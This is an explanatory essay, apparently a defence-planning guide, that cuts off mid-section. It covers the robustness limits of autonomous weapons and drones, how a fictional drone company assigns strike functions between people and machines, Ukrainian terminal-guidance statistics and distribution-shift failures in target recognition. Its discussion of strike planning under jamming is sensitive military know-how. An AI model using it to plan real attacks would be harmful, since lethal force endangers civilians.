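# Limits of autonomous military systems: robustness, flexibility and human-machine teaming in defence planning

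## What autonomous military systems are and what is said to limit them

An autonomous military system is a machine that performs a stated function without further human input once someone activates it. The function can range from keeping an aircraft on course to choosing what to attack. Armed forces already use such machines to shoot down incoming rockets and to guide drones over the last stretch to a target. Few people doubt that these systems can be fast and precise, but there is disagreement about how they perform when the terrain, the weather or the enemy differs from what their designers expected.

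An aircraft that has lost its satellite positioning signal can work out where it is by comparing camera images of the ground with stored satellite images. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that this works best for aircraft flying high, because there is plenty of satellite imagery to match against. It works much less well for low-flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Near a tree line, the camera captures trunks, walls and the sides of vehicles, and nobody has a comparable stock of reference images from that viewpoint, so the method can fail even when the software has no faults.

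### Three claims from 2015

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. He set out the general form of this worry in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a volume that NATO published for defence policymakers. The chapter makes three claims:

1. Autonomous systems, "in their current state", are less robust and less flexible than human intelligence, and there are many tasks that they should not be given.
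2. Teams that combine the best of people and machines will probably make the most capable force.
3. The right balance between human and machine thinking will not always be easy to find.

Scharre supports the first claim by arguing that machine intelligence is "brittle". A machine may beat people at a narrow task such as chess or driving, but it will fail outside its programmed limits, "and often badly". People cope far better with ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings, so he would leave decisions that need judgement or creativity to them. He made one exception, for major advances in methods such as neural networks, which have since become the basis of most AI. The chapter can help planners identify where systems might fail, but it argues from familiar examples and does not measure how often or how far performance drops.

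The case for human-machine teaming is that people and machines have different strengths. Machines do well at tasks that need speed or precision, or that are repetitive and take place in fairly orderly surroundings, while people do well at most other tasks. Scharre's model was a form of chess in which a person and a program play together on one side. For a team to work well, each task also has to reach the better-suited partner in time, and the benefits of the handover have to outweigh its drawbacks. For example, an operator who recognises aircraft better than any computer but needs ten seconds to answer adds little to a ship's defence when the missile arrives in eight.

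The balance between humans and machines is hard to set, partly because machines keep improving, so a division of labour that suits one year's equipment may not suit the next. Operators also have to know when a system is likely to fail, which takes training as well as good design. Against an enemy, a quick machine decision can be worth more than a better human one that comes late. People also judge machines unevenly. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015), a shorter version of the argument, gives the example that even if self-driving cars saved thousands of lives overall, people would dwell on the few accidents that a human driver would have avoided.

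### Autonomy belongs to functions

The first claim is about "autonomous systems", a term that can mean a robot vacuum cleaner to one person and the Terminator to another. Writers have tried to clarify it with scales of autonomy running from low to high, but the scales rarely agree. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. Scharre's chapter proposes three independent dimensions instead.

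The *command relationship* between person and machine is the person's power to approve or stop the machine's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine has started.

*Sophistication* describes how the machine gets from what it senses to what it does. People tend to say "automatic" for simple mechanical devices, such as tripwires, and "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules. Some keep "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code. The boundaries are vague, so two engineers may classify the same device differently.

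The *type of function* is the task the machine takes over, and tasks differ in difficulty and risk. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both use a simple switch and leave the human out of the loop once activated, so they are nearly the same on the first two dimensions. The mine is far more dangerous because of its task, which is the third dimension.

The Lupynis, an FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is controlled partly by a pilot and partly by its onboard computer. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot flew it by hand, selected an old car moving along a dirt road and waited for a red flash, which meant that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The computer takes over for at most the last 500 metres. This is terminal guidance, in which a weapon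 steers itself over the final stretch to a target that a person has already chosen.

| System | Function | Role of the person | How the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Detonating | Out of the loop | A simple switch |
| Missile-defence gun | Firing at incoming missiles | On the loop: an operator watches and can stop it | Sensors and software that detect and track fast objects |
| Lupynis drone | Choosing the target | The pilot chooses | The machine does not decide |
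| Lupynis drone | Steering the last 500 metres | Out of the loop if jamming has cut the link | A neural network that learned from combat footage |

A more intelligent weapon does not necessarily take over more of the decision to attack. The Lupynis can be fully autonomous over the last 500 metres, but it does not choose its own target. The mine is by far the crudest device in the table, yet it is the only one that will kill a person whom nobody selected or had any chance to spare.

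News reports, too, often need to be read with attention to which functions are autonomous. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that selected its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Andrew Williams, Scharre's co-editor, preferred the phrase "system with autonomous functions" for this reason. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, similarly argue that critics of military AI should name the system they mean and its purpose, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. The term "autonomous system" is acceptable as long as the writer also states which function is autonomous.

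### Robustness, flexibility and brittleness

Scharre's chapter uses "robust" and "flexible" almost as a pair. They are different properties, and armed forces get them in different ways.

Both depend on a system's operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, sensors, radio links, targets and enemy behaviour that its designers intended it to handle. *Robustness* is how well the system performs, without modification, when conditions differ from those. A vehicle detector developed in clear weather is robust to fog if it still finds vehicles in fog, but it may not be robust to snow or camouflage nets. A claim that a system is robust therefore needs to specify the change in conditions, much as a claim that it is autonomous needs to specify the function it performs autonomously.

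*Flexibility* is how readily a system can take on a new task or situation, either by itself or after someone changes it. A unit that can switch its drones from watching a road to relaying radio messages is flexible, even if the drones themselves have learned nothing. The US Army's Task Force ODIN had similar flexibility in Iraq in 2006. In Steckler's account, it assigned drones according to the needs of each mission, some to give continuous cover from overhead and others to extend radio contact beyond the line of sight. Much of that flexibility came from the people, who kept experimenting and upgrading the hardware and software.

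*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance outside the intended conditions. Suppose two detectors each find 90 of every 100 vehicles in clear air, but in light fog one finds 80 and the other finds 15. Only the second is brittle, and testers could not have told them apart from a trial in clear air.

A force can be robust without being flexible, and vice versa. The detector that works in fog may be useless for finding boats, and its maker may need a year to change that. A different detector may fail in fog but get new software within a week that fixes the problem. Which property is better depends on when conditions change. A drone has to be robust before it takes off, because nobody can retrain it during an attack. Flexibility helps over days or months, provided that the unit survives the first surprise and somebody reports what went wrong.

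### Why armed forces want autonomy anyway

Scharre gave several reasons in 2015 for buying autonomous military systems even though they are easily disrupted, and four of those reasons still make up most of the case for them.

*Speed* is the oldest reason for using autonomy. A salvo of rockets or missiles can leave too little time for a person to identify each one and approve each shot. The machine's decision does not have to be as good as a human's if being faster brings a large enough advantage.

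Autonomous systems gain *endurance* from having no crew. An uncrewed aircraft can stay up longer than a pilot could stay alert, and a commander can send it where the risk to a person would be too high.

*Mass* means putting more weapons into the field with the same number of people. Scharre expected armed forces to move from one person controlling one vehicle to one person directing many. That shift has been slow, and many drones still need a whole crew each. According to Steckler, drone swarms were still immature as of August 2026, and the head of The Fourth Law had called the state of the technology "overstated".

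*Operation without radio links* has become the most pressing reason for autonomy in Ukraine, where both sides jam satellite navigation and the signal between pilot and drone. Jamming has much less effect on a drone that can finish the flight by itself. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. According to the same evidence, the precision of the strikes remained low. The Fourth Law sells its guidance modules for about $300 per drone.

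Those figures are much of the reason an imperfect autonomous drone is appealing. Once a drone loses its link, even a skilled pilot cannot help it, so the alternative to brittle guidance is no guidance. But many units in Ukraine now fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed and keep the pilot in control throughout. Jamming therefore creates a demand for autonomy only where a cable or some other protected link will not do.

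### What is in use in 2026

The longest-established systems are defensive, such as guns and missiles that protect ships and bases, and devices on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rounds. By 2015 at least 30 nations had deployed or were developing such weapons, which can select and fire on targets under human supervision. Scharre pointed out that they had been used only narrowly, to protect places and vehicles with people in them, with operators close enough to shut them down by hand. The conditions also suit these systems unusually well, because very few harmless objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile.

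Offensive weapons that find their own targets also existed before the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that matches its target description. Such weapons were rare in 2015, and Scharre treated them as exceptions to the usual practice of having people choose the specific targets.

Much of the newer software does not fire weapons. Maven, a US system that helps staff process possible targets, raised the number they could handle from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 with computer vision. According to an official whom Steckler cites, that rose to 5,000 after Maven added Anthropic's language model Claude. Maven sorts and describes, and a person is still involved between its output and the strike.

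Autonomy is changing fastest in attack drones. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described Ukraine's drones as still manually flown, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the last part of the way. *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (AsiaOne, 2026) also described drones there as "still mostly flown by pilots". In that article, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said AI might eventually become faster than the people in the loop, who would then slow decisions down.

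The word "mostly" is needed because there are signs of exceptions. In July, *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reported on a Russian drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility. Its wreck held a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, took this as a sign that navigation, target acquisition and attack would all become fully autonomous. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, but much weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, since a drone can fly to a fixed site whose position a person entered before launch.

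McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). On September 30, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should begin work in late 2027 and cover autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

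The officers who will have to use these machines face more specific questions, such as which parts of a job to give to the drones and which to keep for the crews. For example, the commander of a fictional drone company must make that choice when planning to find and strike armoured vehicles along a 40 km road while the enemy jams the company's radio links. All figures for the company are illustrative.

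## Breaking a mission into functions and assigning them

The company's order is to stop armoured vehicles from using the road for one day. This involves several jobs that differ in difficulty and danger, so a planner starts by splitting the mission into functions, parts that can each be assigned to a person or a machine. Six are enough for a first plan: navigating to the road, searching it, identifying what the search finds, deciding whether to attack, guiding a drone to the target and assessing the damage.

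For each function, the planner records the operating conditions, the time available, the severity of an error, whether anyone can undo the error, and what happens if the radio link fails. The time available limits how much a person can contribute. If a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h is visible only in a 500-metre gap between two woods, the company has 45 seconds to identify it, decide and lock a drone on to it. Severity and reversibility need separate entries. Missing a vehicle may have serious consequences, but another drone can still find it further along the road, whereas nobody can undo a strike on a civilian lorry.

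The entry on the radio link matters most to a company under jamming. For each function that needs the link, the commander can assign the work to the machine, use a jam-resistant link, or have the drone break off when the link fails.

### Matching functions to strengths

The oldest way to assign functions is to give each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, in which he and nine colleagues compared people with the machines of the day on 11 abilities.

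| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
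| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Scharre's division of labour in 2015 was much the same. For the drone company, the list clearly favours a machine for steering and a person for the decision to attack. It is less helpful with the search, because watching an empty road for hours is routine work that suits a machine, but spotting a faint shape under a tree was a human strength in 1951. Some entries are also out of date, since computers now store far more than any person and recognise many visual patterns. Fitts and his colleagues expected this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do.

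Critics have found plenty of gaps in the Fitts list, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects many of them. The list leaves out fatigue, cost and the surrounding organisation. It has no place for tasks that people and machines do equally well or that neither does well, and it treats the assignment as fixed, although a person and a machine could take turns. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory that explains past decisions, because it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. They do not defend it as a guide to engineering new systems, though a planner can use it for a quick first guess.

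### Stages and levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into four stages: information acquisition, analysis, decision and action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the drone company, searching is information acquisition, identifying is analysis, choosing to attack is the decision, and guiding the drone is the action.

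A ten-point scale describes how far decisions and actions are automated. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. To choose a level, designers first ask how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, skills and tendency to rely on the machine too much. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. By these criteria, a high level is easier to justify for gathering information than for a decision that could kill someone.

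Levels become harder to use when links can fail. Suppose an engineer sets the attack decision at level 6, with ten seconds for a veto. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can veto the attack before the ten seconds run out, so the drone is in effect at level 10, even though its software has not changed. The level therefore describes an arrangement between person and machine at a particular moment, not a fixed property of the drone.

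In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board argued against using levels of autonomy because they focus designers on the computer rather than on how well the computer and the person perform together. A single mission also involves many functions at once, some performed by the machine and some by people, and the mix changes from one phase to the next. The board wanted designers to ask instead which people make which decisions at each level of command, how the division of work shifts during the mission, and what trade-offs follow.

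This objection applies most strongly to giving a whole system a single number. The 2000 model mostly avoids it, because designers can set a level for each stage and change it during use, though they still have to specify what triggers the change. A higher level is also not always better. In Williams and Scharre's volume, Theunissen and Suarez argue that for many tasks the best solution combines autonomous and human control.

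### What each party needs from the other

Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that moving a function from a person to a machine changes the rest of the work, which Fitts's list and the four stages make easy to overlook. According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses to trade against each other. Dekker later wrote that exploiting a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often unexpected ones. He and Woods urged developers to work on making automated systems good "team players" instead of asking who does what.

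Terminal guidance relieves the pilot of steering in the last seconds, but the pilot now has to judge when to lock on, check that the lock is on the right object and notice if it slips. A pilot who seldom flies the final approach by hand may also be worse at it when the guidance module fails.

Even with Dekker and Woods's advice, somebody still has to decide what to build. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's reply that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon the question of allocation. They add that theories about people and machines complementing each other provide no explicit basis for deciding whether to automate a given function.

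Interdependence analysis covers who does what, and adds what the parties need from each other. Johnson and colleagues developed it for teams of people and robots and set it out in *Coactive Design* (2014). The analyst breaks a task into small steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For every step, the analyst considers each party in turn as the performer, with the other in support. The performer may be able to do the step alone, alone but not reliably, only with help, or not at all. The supporter's help may be essential, useful, or impossible. The analyst records these ratings in a table, which shows where the team has several ways of doing the job and where it has only one.

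Designers then work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. At the moment of lock-on, the pilot must be able to see which object the drone is tracking, know what the drone will do if the vehicle disappears behind trees, and cancel if necessary. The drone's software needs an unambiguous signal of the pilot's choice, an estimate of how long the pilot will keep correcting the course, and a way to prompt the pilot to choose again if the lock is weak. Under jamming, most of this has to happen before the handover, because the pilot and drone can't communicate afterwards.

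This answers much of Dekker and Woods's objection, because the new work that automation creates for the pilot gets its own row in the analysis. But analysts can enter only the dependencies they think of, and some changes in people's work appear only after months of use. The company would have to repeat the analysis after its first missions.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance on Ukraine's FPV drones is the best-documented case of such a division of labour in combat. Steckler puts the share of drones reaching their targets at roughly 10–20 percent without it and around 70–80 percent with it. These figures come from CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and are based on agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. That is weaker evidence than a trial comparing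 similar crews with and without the module, and some interviewees may have had an interest in the result.

The gain also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rise to 75 percent is therefore a fivefold gain for a pilot who starts at 15 percent, but less than a doubling for one who starts at 40 percent. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits its own ranges only if the starting rate is close to 20 percent.

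Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, provides a rough check by reporting the results of the piloted drones his team flew in the Donbas over six months. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The share falls to 20–30 percent if it includes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. If terminal guidance had turned all of those into hits, the team's success rate would have been 74 percent.

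The CSIS figures are therefore plausible, but they are close to the best this team could have achieved by defeating enemy jamming. Guidance might also have helped when drones lost their signal near the ground or behind buildings. It would not have helped with the warheads that failed to detonate in about a tenth of sorties, or with the quarter of drones that had faults and could not take off.

How much jamming a guidance module can defeat depends on where the jammer is. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of about 200–300 metres around a valuable target. A pilot who locks on from further away hands control to the module before the signal fails. Russia also jams much larger areas with powerful equipment, which can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to lock on to. VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, partly solves this problem with a cruise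 mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

Low precision here means that the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its most vulnerable point, so the company should expect to disable some vehicles without destroying them. If the link survives, a pilot using VGI-9 can still adjust the drone's path slightly towards thinner armour. Some human control therefore remains useful after the machine has taken over.

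Despite these limits, the division of labour seems to have helped. CSIS estimates that units often need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine, and that operators can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. According to Jajcay, the basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, and graduates still need practice.

Newer evidence mostly concerns how widely forces use the technology. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use began on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones, which have a range of over 200 km, and that most of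 the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a newer estimate, from the broadcaster Forces News, that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. This is not a measured hit rate, and it is so close to the CSIS estimate that it may come from the same evidence.

The use of fibre-optic cables has also grown. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones on cables now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jajcay notes that cables can snag and make it hard for a drone to circle or turn back, and that 10 km of cable roughly doubles the drone's price. The figures for terminal guidance compare it with piloting over a vulnerable radio link, so they do not show that it is better than a cable where the range and terrain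 allow one.

### The company's first assignment

The commander can now fill in a first version of the function table. The times are illustrative, and the 45 seconds cover identification, decision and lock-on together.

| Function | Conditions that matter most | Time available | Worst likely error, and whether anyone can undo it | If the radio link fails | First assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
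| Navigate | Satellite jamming, landmarks, flying height | 20 minutes | Losing a drone; the company can send another | The drone can continue | Machine, on a route that a person sets |
| Search | Tree cover, light, length of road | Hours | Missing a vehicle; another drone may find it later | The company receives no images | Machine flags possible vehicles, person reviews them |
| Identify | Camouflage, wrecks, civilian traffic | Part of 45 seconds | Mistaking a civilian lorry for a target; a person can correct this until the strike | Nobody can check the image | Person, with a suggestion from the machine |
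| Decide to attack | People nearby, value of the target | Part of 45 seconds | Killing civilians; nobody can undo it | No new attack | Person |
| Guide to the target | Vehicle speed, trees, smoke | 20 seconds | Hitting something else; nobody can undo it | The drone continues to the chosen target | Machine, after a person locks it on |
| Assess damage | Smoke, light, a second drone to watch | Minutes | Wasting a drone or leaving a working vehicle; a second look can correct either | The company waits for recorded video | Person |

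The assignments for guiding and deciding match current practice in Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that pilots there hand guidance to the machine for the last few hundred metres, while people keep control of lethal decisions.

Identification is much less settled. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. Kostiuk and colleagues describe systems ranging from simple ones that follow visual contrast and need no training data to more advanced ones that classify types of object and can stay locked on in cluttered surroundings. Even the advanced ones may do worse on this road because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

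Delays could also make the assignment unworkable. If an image takes 10 seconds to reach the company and an analyst needs 20 seconds to identify the vehicle, 15 of the 45 seconds remain for the decision and the lock-on. If jamming stretches the transmission to 30 seconds, the vehicle will reach the trees before the analyst identifies it. The commander could then wait for the next gap or post an observer closer to the road. She could also let the machine identify the vehicle, but then a person would be approving an attack on something nobody had checked. The table would still list the decision as human, even though its most important premise came from the machine.

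When a mission assigns navigation to the machine, the choice of method depends on flying height. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range drones that match the ground to stored satellite images, a method that Steckler noted works poorly at low height. Visual odometry, which tracks a drone's movement from one camera image to the next, has had the opposite weakness. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground seen from higher up had too few distinct features, and that improvements later raised the limit to 300 metres. A drone that crosses country at 500 metres and then descends to the road may need both methods.

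A mistake in damage assessment sends the next drone to the wrong place. Most of the sorties Jajcay recorded, at about $500 each, were against targets that another weapon had already hit successfully. A drone that explodes on impact cannot film the result, so the company has to keep a second drone in the area or accept that it will sometimes attack a wreck.

The commander should also compare several arrangements before choosing one. In Williams and Scharre's volume, Arbour, MacLeod and Bourdon advise planners to define more combinations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft early on, rather than only replacing one platform with another. The company might use cable drones on the nearest 10 km of road and guided radio drones beyond that. It would have to decide before the mission because crews cannot swap guidance modules between drone types in the field, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. CSIS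 reports that fitting one manufacturer's module to a new model takes from several weeks to a month.

### Finding failures at the handovers

Several of these uncertainties arise where work passes between a person and a machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to examine such handovers during design, when changes are still fairly cheap. It has five steps:

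1. Draw a diagram of the activity, with a separate lane for each person or machine.
2. Mark every point where information or control crosses from one lane to another.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each crossing.
4. Reword those failures to fit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. The analyst asks whether the operator will use the machine's output as its designer intended, misuse it, or ignore it. The analyst also asks how often the output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same result. Other questions are how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, how the machine handles uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually near the edge of the operating conditions.

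Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unexpected aircraft into the landing order. If the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time, the assistant provides no benefit. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the assistant or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The underlying cause may be unusual data or software that reacts too strongly to small changes. The example shows how to use the method but is not evidence that designers who use it build safer systems. The fifth step also relies heavily on the analyst's knowledge because Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing failures.

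The company can apply the same steps to lock-on. Suppose a pilot selects an armoured vehicle, dust blows across the road, and the lock jumps to a bus behind it because the tracker is unstable. A pilot who is watching can cancel the attack if the link is working, but nobody can if jamming has cut it. The designer could require the lock to hold steady for two seconds before the drone takes over, and could make the drone break off the attack if the tracked object suddenly changes shape or position. The first rule uses two of the 45 seconds, and the second will abort some attacks on real targets. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how often the lock slips in dust, smoke and poor light.

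## Estimating how performance falls when conditions change

How often a drone's tracker loses its target depends on the weather, the light and the traffic. Suppose the maker of the company's drones reports that the tracker held its target in 95 of 100 test flights, all over dry farmland in summer. The tests measured performance well in those conditions, but the company will fly over snow in January, so its commander has to estimate how far the 95 percent success rate will fall.

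Performance falls because of distribution shift, the difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. The size of the fall depends on what the model learned and on what has changed.

### What a model learns

To build a vehicle detector, an engineer collects images, has people mark the vehicles in them and runs a training program. The program gradually adjusts millions of numbers in the model until its outputs closely match the marks. The model can learn any pattern that reduces its error on those images.

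Some of these patterns belong to the vehicle, such as a gun barrel or a pair of tracks, and others belong to the place where the images were taken. If most of the tanks stand on pale sand in strong sun, a dark shape with a hard shadow is a good sign of a tank, and it may be easier to learn than the outline of a turret. Testers usually score the model on images held back from training, but these come from the same desert, where the shadow indicates a tank as well as the turret does. Testers therefore cannot tell from the score which of the two the model relies on.

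A detector that relies on shadows to find tanks misses them under a cloudy winter sky. False alarms can rise at the same time, because bare bushes look like dark shapes on pale ground.

### Why confidence can stay high

A detector normally attaches a confidence score to each object, and an operator might hope that the score would fall in unfamiliar conditions. Sometimes it does, but nothing guarantees it. Many classifiers first compute a raw number for each category and then convert these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, where $a$ is the raw number for "vehicle" and $b$ the one for "background", the confidence that the object is a vehicle is

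$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The confidence depends only on the gap between $a$ and $b$. A clear picture of a lorry might produce 4 and 1, which gives a confidence of 95 percent. A strange picture might produce −2 and −5, meaning that neither category fits well, but the confidence is still 95 percent. The formula has no term for how far the picture is from the training data.

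Engineers can calibrate the scores so that about 90 of every 100 objects marked "90 percent" are vehicles. They usually do this with pictures from familiar conditions, so the calibration may not hold when conditions change.

### Three kinds of change

Different kinds of change in conditions can harm performance in different ways. The table shows these changes for a detector and for a control policy, which is a rule that turns what a machine senses into its next action. In reinforcement learning, software finds such a rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator that returns a numerical reward.

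| What changes | For a vehicle detector | For a control policy learned in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The appearance or behaviour of familiar things | The same lorry in snow, from directly above or through a thermal camera | Wind, motor response or camera delay differs from the simulator's |
| How common things are | Armoured vehicles make up 1 in 100 objects instead of 1 in 10 | Gusts that were rare in the simulator occur on every flight |
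| A kind of thing that was absent from training | A tank that has lost its turret | A power cable across the route, when the simulator had no cables |

A change in appearance alters the detector's error rates, and nobody knows the new rates until someone measures them. If targets only become rarer, the detector can still recognise each vehicle as well as before, but a smaller share of its alerts will be correct. A planner who knows roughly how common targets are can correct for that with arithmetic. The detector has no suitable category for a new kind of object, so it either ignores the object or misclassifies it. An enemy can cause any of these changes on purpose, for example with decoys or nets.

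Control policies have a further problem because each action affects what the machine senses next. A detector's error on one image need not affect the next, but a policy that banks too steeply in an unfamiliar wind puts the drone at an angle and speed that its training may never have covered, and must then control it from there. If each control step carried a 1 percent chance of leaving familiar conditions permanently, about 63 percent of flights would do so within 100 steps (again, illustrative numbers).

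### The Air Force and Maven cases

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experiment with a target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

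The 90 percent was the program's own confidence score, and no official had measured or claimed 90 percent accuracy. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. It is also impossible to tell how much the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles each contributed, because all three changed at once. The case is good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it does little to help a planner predict the next collapse. Air Force Times repeated both figures in 2026 and reported no later result for the program.

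Maven, the US targeting software, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an account of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. Its training data came largely from deserts. Air Force Times reports the same percentages and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives a human rate for those conditions, in which people would presumably do worse too.

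Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, described the problem with snow in an interview with The Wire China. Once Maven's algorithms worked well enough in deserts, US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent, and began to recover only after the team collected new images and its suppliers retrained the algorithms.

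Snow and greenery changed how familiar objects looked, but a tank without a turret was almost a new kind of object. The failure with the turretless tank is especially relevant to the company's damage assessment, because a wreck and a working tank require opposite decisions.

The 60 percent figure is now more than two years old, and most newer evidence doesn't measure detection rates. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the wider software platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS gives no detection rate, and a team can process targets much faster even if the detector is no more accurate.

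Evidence about detectors carried on the weapon is less encouraging. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US was developing. She attributed this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to many types of drone, so distribution shift was not the only cause.

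### A controlled test of brittleness

In these cases, officials and reporters describe what went wrong after several conditions had changed at once. In a simulation, researchers can change one condition at a time. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) did this in *Brittle by Design?* with a firefighting mission, using reinforcement learning to train software that coordinates five seaplanes and five electric aircraft.

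Every ten simulated minutes, the coordinator gave each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting houses or building a line to contain the fire. The aircraft then picked their own targets within that tactic. A mission ended when the fire was contained, when it escaped a 10 by 10 km area, or after 24 hours. The score was 1 minus the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths), each measured as a share of the worst possible. If the fire escaped, the score dropped by another point, so a negative score means an escaped fire.

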